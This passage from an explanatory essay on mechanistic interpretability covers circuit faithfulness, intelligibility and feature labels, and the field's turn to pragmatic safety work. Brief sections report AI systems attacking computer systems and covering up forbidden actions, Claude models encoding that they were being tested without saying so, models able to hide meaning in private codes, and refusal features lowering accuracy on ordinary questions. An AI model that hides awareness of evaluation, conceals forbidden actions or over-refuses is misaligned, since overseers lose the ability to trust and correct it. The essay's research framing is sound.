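Deleting the circuit's nodes from the full network severely damaged its performance, so the remaining nodes could not adequately replace them. The explanation is close to what a circuit claim requires, because every box and arrow in the diagram corresponds to an actual part of the network and no box contains further computation that the diagram leaves out.

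A second circuit determines whether a Python list ends with one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a longer list should dilute the signal. Two open brackets average 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues predicted that the network would fail on long nested lists, and the complete network did. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is better evidence for the explanation than a good score on the original task.

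However, the search selects circuits for small size and correct answers, not for agreement with the network. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results but also reported evidence that the circuits don't match the networks' "true computations". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

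A sparse network also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally capable dense one, and Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse networks ever to match the most capable systems. The results also don't automatically carry over to dense networks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many single weights in sparse transformers have an understandable role, which isn't true of dense ones.

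To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network together with *bridges*, simple maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense network. They changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense network, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on when to write a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense network represents the same properties, but not that it processes them through the same 9 connections. As with any patch, the change might also work through a route the dense network doesn't normally use.

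### Networks with an answer key

Researchers can write a program and compile it into a transformer's weights instead of training the network. Because they know every part and connection in advance, they can check whether a circuit-finding method recovers them. Miller and colleagues used hand-written transformers for the same purpose.

Testing a method on a network whose mechanism is known can also show that the method reproduces the behaviour but gets the mechanism wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the transcoders behind attribution graphs on a small logical network with a known structure. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output. The seven Copenhagen features that collapsed into a single layer raised the same concern.

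A method that fails on a compiled network is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere. Success is less informative, because a compiled network can be much tidier than a trained one, with no remnants of memorisation and no neurons shared between properties.

### What is certified, and what is inferred?

The cases compare as follows against the two clauses of 3M and the requirement that a model run on new inputs:

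| Explanation | Real parts (a) | Causal relations (b) | Runs on new inputs | What is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition by rotation | Yes, as directions | Partly; the middle step changed | Yes | How the network answers every pair |
| Attend to the largest number and copy it | Yes | Yes, approximately | Yes | A minimum accuracy |
| Verified image circuit | Yes | Only that the circuit is sufficient | Within the verified range | Agreement within δ |
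| String-closing circuit | Yes | Plausible but disputed | Yes, on this task | It performs the task when isolated |
| Compiled program | Yes | Yes | Yes | The whole mechanism |

The last row is the only case where the explanation is certain to describe the mechanism, because the researchers wrote the mechanism themselves. In the other rows, that is an inference, which is strongest for addition because so many kinds of evidence agree.

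Whether even the addition network is completely explained depends on which contrast the explanation must account for. The five circles and the way the neurons combine them nearly explain why the network answers 37 rather than 38, but they don't explain why 37 gets its exact score. The string-closing circuit covers only one of a language model's many thousands of behaviours, in a network built to make such circuits easy to find.

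## Must a circuit explanation be understandable, and to whom?

Neither clause of 3M mentions the people who will use an explanation. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes, and most readers can follow it in a minute or two. A 12,000-node diagram of some other behaviour would satisfy both clauses just as well if every node were real and every arrow stood for a causal relation. In a companion to their paper on mechanisms, Cao and Yamins add that an explanation must be intelligible, by which they mean "cognitively manipulable". People should be able to change something in the explanation and see what would follow, in their heads or with tools that answer such questions efficiently.

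### Foreseeing an answer without calculating it

The Gabor model of V1 easily meets this condition. Its formula describes a set of filters, each of which responds best to edges at one angle. Anyone who understands the formula can tell, without running the model, that removing the filters for horizontal edges would make the model worse at detecting them, and that a bar tilted slightly away from a filter's preferred angle would still excite that filter.

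A deep network that recognises objects has too many layers between the image and the answer for anyone to picture the result, and there may be no short formula for its trained weights. Cao and Yamins see no reason to expect a short formula for a brain either, since long optimisation tends to produce complicated solutions. Yet an early layer of such a deep network predicts V1 responses better than Gabor filters do.

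In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2018) argues that this trade-off is common. She borrows a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who took it from the physicist Werner Heisenberg. By this criterion, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A perfect oracle would not meet the criterion, because its users would learn every answer without grasping how it arrived at them.

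One of her cases is the software that turns activity in the motor cortex into movements of a robotic arm. An early method, from 1986, assumes that each neuron fires most when a person intends to move in its preferred direction, and that its firing falls off as a cosine on either side. The decoder draws an arrow for each neuron along its preferred direction, reverses the arrow if the neuron fires less than average, and adds up the arrows. Suppose four neurons respond to an intended movement at 60°:

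| Preferred direction | Change in firing | Arrow (right, up) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +4.0 | (4.0, 0) |
| Up | +6.9 | (0, 6.9) |
| Left | −4.0 | (4.0, 0) |
| Down | −6.9 | (0, 6.9) |

The arrows add up to (8.0, 13.8), which points at 60°. A second neuron that prefers rightward movement would add another (4.0, 0) and shift the estimate to 49°. Anyone could have guessed without doing the sum that the error would be to the right, so the example meets de Regt's criterion.

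Neuroscientists now think that the cosine assumption and the assumption that preferred directions are evenly spread are both false, though the brain compensates for the uneven spread when a person uses the decoder in real time. Later decoders are more accurate and harder to understand. Chirimuuta concludes that understanding need not come from accurate representations and often comes from idealisations.

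That conclusion is awkward for 3M, because a false assumption about neurons doesn't correspond to anything in the mechanism. Circuit researchers can also be tempted to favor an account that is easy to understand over one that is accurate. The three-step account of the indirect-object task is far easier to grasp than 26 attention heads with backups, but it breaks down when both names are repeated. It still provides some understanding, but people who rely on it need to know where it fails.

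### Explaining a network by its task

Cao and Yamins think we can also make a deep network intelligible by explaining why it has the form it has. Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a one-layer network to transmit images while keeping its total activity low. It developed filters much like Gabor filters, although nobody had built them in. This suggests that V1 neurons prefer edges because edge filters can transmit images with little total activity. Cao and Yamins prefer a more demanding version of this explanation, in which V1 has its form because it feeds a deeper system that must recognise objects.

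An explanation of this kind depends on how tightly the task constrains the solution. The task explains a feature if every successful system must share it. When many different systems would succeed, the one we observe is largely a historical accident, and Cao and Yamins accept that there is then no "why" to discover.

They argue that object recognition tightly constrains the mechanisms that can perform it, because otherwise networks trained only on labelled photographs would be very unlikely to predict neural recordings. They compare this to the discovery of DNA's structure, where the X-ray pattern would have been very unlikely if the real molecule had differed much from the model. But Han and colleagues found that convolutional networks and transformers predict the same recordings about equally well, so a good prediction rules out far fewer mechanisms than the X-ray pattern did.

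Trained networks suit this approach better than brains in one respect, because researchers know exactly what training optimised. For example, to continue A B C A B with C, a head in a two-layer transformer can look for "the token after B", but only once an earlier component has recorded that B came before C. The task and the architecture therefore make a two-step mechanism likely before anyone inspects the network.

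Constraints don't reveal which heads carry out the two steps, and they don't always determine what those steps are. Researchers knew exactly what the modular-addition networks had to compute, and still revised their account of where the two numbers combine. Reasoning from constraints can suggest what to look for and rule out some diagrams as impossible, but it takes interventions on the network to find out whether the remaining diagram is right.

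### Does an explanation need an audience?

Craver and Kaplan don't make understanding a condition of explanation. As Colaço and colleagues describe their view, a model can explain a system even if people understand the model only minimally. A correct circuit diagram with 12,000 nodes would therefore count as an explanation even if nobody had managed to use it yet.

Sullivan (2022) also denies that opacity prevents understanding, but for a different reason. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* discusses Deep Patient, a network that predicts future illness from patients' medical data. Sullivan argues that when doctors want to learn about a disease from such a network, their main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the network to the disease. They need to know which broad features the network relies on and whether those features matter to the disease. The details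 of its internal workings are much less important.

Critics reply that this is true only of a weak kind of understanding, and that people who can't explain the network can't use it to explain the disease. Sullivan and Jensen also differ on what an opaque network offers in the meantime. Sullivan compares it to a toy model that gives a how-possibly explanation, whereas Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats such networks as phenomenological models. In Craver's terms, that would put them one grade below a how-possibly explanation.

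Under Sullivan's argument, interpretability researchers still need to look inside the network, because its internals are their target. For them, link uncertainty is doubt about whether a diagram matches the network, which ablation and patching can reduce. *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* qualifies Sullivan's position by arguing that a model needs both stronger external evidence and greater internal transparency when mistakes would do more harm. Someone deciding whether to release a network may therefore need a better circuit explanation than a curious researcher does.

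Colaço and colleagues distinguish the complaint that a model is hard to understand from the complaint that the mapping from the model to its target is. A deep network used as a model of vision has both problems, since its organisation is obscure and so is the regression that links its activations to firing rates.

In circuit research, the algorithm is usually clear but the mapping to the network is obscure. An algorithm with the single variable "which name comes first" is easy to understand, but when Sutter and colleagues fitted it to untrained networks, the alignment map was itself a neural network that nobody could read. By contrast, the formula S = (2p − q)/3, which located a sum in two neurons of the adding network, is as clear as the algorithm. A rotation of several thousand activations is harder to understand than that formula but easier than a neural network. An obscure mapping is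 more dangerous than an obscure algorithm, because readers get their sense of understanding from the diagram, but whether the diagram is true of the network depends on the mapping.

What people find intelligible also changes with experience and over time. Colaço and colleagues point out that people who build deep networks every day find them less mysterious than outsiders do, and that ideas one generation found unintelligible have become basic science for the next.

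### What does a feature label predict?

Most boxes in a circuit diagram have a short label, which a person or an AI system wrote after looking at examples. The label makes the diagram readable, and it is also a testable claim about when the component will be active.

Early results were poor. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) recalls a 2023 study in which the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Another project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (The count treats a neuron's positive and negative sides separately.)

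The old and new figures come from different networks and different tools, so they don't measure progress on one scale. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations researchers include. Some apparent confusion came from the tools. One tool examined only the preceding text, so it missed that a neuron for the *Titanic* often became active just before the word "boat". Until researchers noticed this, the neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs. Other neurons make sense only when you know how they developed. One began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

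Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written descriptions of neurons more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They checked whether a description could be used to pick out the texts that activate a neuron, simulate its activations, and write new inputs that activate it. The last test is the hardest to pass by luck. They conclude that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable".

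A label can still be accurate on average but fail in the cases that matter. One neuron that Tigges and colleagues describe responds to Colorado but has a rare "tornado" mode. If 99 of every 100 activations concern Colorado, the label "Colorado" is 99% accurate, but it would mislead anyone who used it to study weather reports. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) raises this worry about the Goodfire results in general, accepting much of the work but asking whether it extends beyond the tested prompts, because people wanted interpretability to help them anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

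A label may also describe only what activates a component and leave out its effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. A reader could use it to predict many activations correctly without knowing what the neuron contributes. Arrows in a circuit diagram run both into and out of a component, so its label needs to cover both what activates it and what it does.

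### Large graphs and explanations by AI systems

An attribution graph with correct labels may still be too big to follow. Even after pruning, it can contain hundreds of features, so researchers group similar ones by hand, as they did with the Texas features behind the answer "Austin". Grouping adds a second mapping, from each group to its features, which can be wrong even if every feature is labelled correctly. A group labelled "Texas" might contain twenty features, only five of which affect the answer.

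Software could help people query the full graph instead. Cao and Yamins allow for such tools, but there has to be a limit, because people can already query a network by running it on a different input, and that doesn't make the network an explanation of itself. A tool improves understanding if people who have used it for a while can predict answers they haven't looked up. A shorter description isn't enough either. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* links understanding to compression, but adds that a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original file.

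AI systems can also write the explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. They scored the pair only on how closely the rebuilt activation matched the original. The pair could therefore score well even if the descriptions were in a private code in which, for example, "ocean" stood for a date.

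The descriptions read plausibly and became more informative during training. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they indicated that the network sometimes encoded that it was being tested when its output didn't mention this, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported this finding with independent methods. Such checks are essential because fluent text is persuasive even when it is inaccurate. Even a correct description, like a successful probe, doesn't show that later components use the information it describes.

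Perhaps people needn't read the explanation at all. An AI agent might easily follow a graph of 12,000 nodes and report that the network will refuse a certain request. The graph would be intelligible to the agent, but the person who received the report would have to trust the prediction without understanding the reasons for it. The agent could do better by teaching that person a simpler account and the cases where it fails.

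### Can people or AI systems use a circuit?

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary test of whether knowledge of a circuit helps people control a network. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. They traced the drop to an interaction between features for harm and features for refusal, which made certain attention heads attend less to the correct answer. They identified a single refusal feature as responsible, and steering against it raised accuracy to 93%.

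The recovery is impressively large, and the circuit account showed the researchers where to intervene, but they may not have needed the whole account. Someone who knew only that a feature represented refusal might have tried suppressing it anyway. A comparison with that simpler strategy would show how much the attention pathway added. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) offers some evidence that connections are informative, reporting that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour.

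*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether descriptions of individual neurons are useful. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search used descriptions, example passages and the words each neuron promotes to choose neurons that should detect harmful text. The chosen neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in networks after further training. The descriptions are therefore informative, though much of their usefulness comes from knowing what individual neurons do rather than how they work together.

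To test intelligibility directly, researchers could give some people a circuit diagram and others only examples of the network's behaviour, then ask both groups to predict the network's answers to unfamiliar prompts. If the people with the diagram predicted no better, the diagram might still be accurate, but it wouldn't be cognitively manipulable for them.

### Useful tools or complete explanations?

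Several researchers who once hoped to explain whole networks have changed their aims. Neel Nanda, who helped work out how a network adds modulo 113, leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. They measure progress on *proxy tasks*, which stand in for a safety goal and give a clear result. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the network or reading its written reasoning, and developing complex ones only when those fail.

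Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises when it is being tested, in which adding a direction to the network's activations worked better than more complex methods. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand networks' mechanisms. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with descriptions at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer networks can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less. Another is that the team needs to investigate incidents in which AI systems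 attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and to explain the causes to the public.

Investigators of such incidents often ask an etiological question about what caused a particular event, as when someone asks why a particular balloon burst. The answer may be a line in the prompt, which the public can understand without seeing a circuit. But preventing similar incidents may require a constitutive explanation of how the network turned that line into an attack.

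The pragmatic approach is sensible for people who must make decisions about networks now, but success on a proxy task doesn't establish a circuit claim. Makelov and colleagues showed that intervening on a direction can change a network's behaviour through a route the network doesn't normally use. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh complains that the approach mixes two goals and argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. Researchers can reasonably pursue both, as long as they don't present progress on the metric as evidence about the mechanism.

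Cammarata still hopes for broad mechanistic understanding, and proposes to get it by studying networks' own neurons and circuits with large numbers of AI-run experiments. This hope depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argues that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if it is false. Cao and Yamins are less hopeful about finding short descriptions, but don't rule them out.

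The new results on neurons support the optimists about the parts of a network, but understanding the whole is harder. In a network with a million neurons, a 3% gap leaves 30,000 neurons unexplained. Even a complete list of what each neuron does wouldn't let anyone predict how the network will answer a new question.
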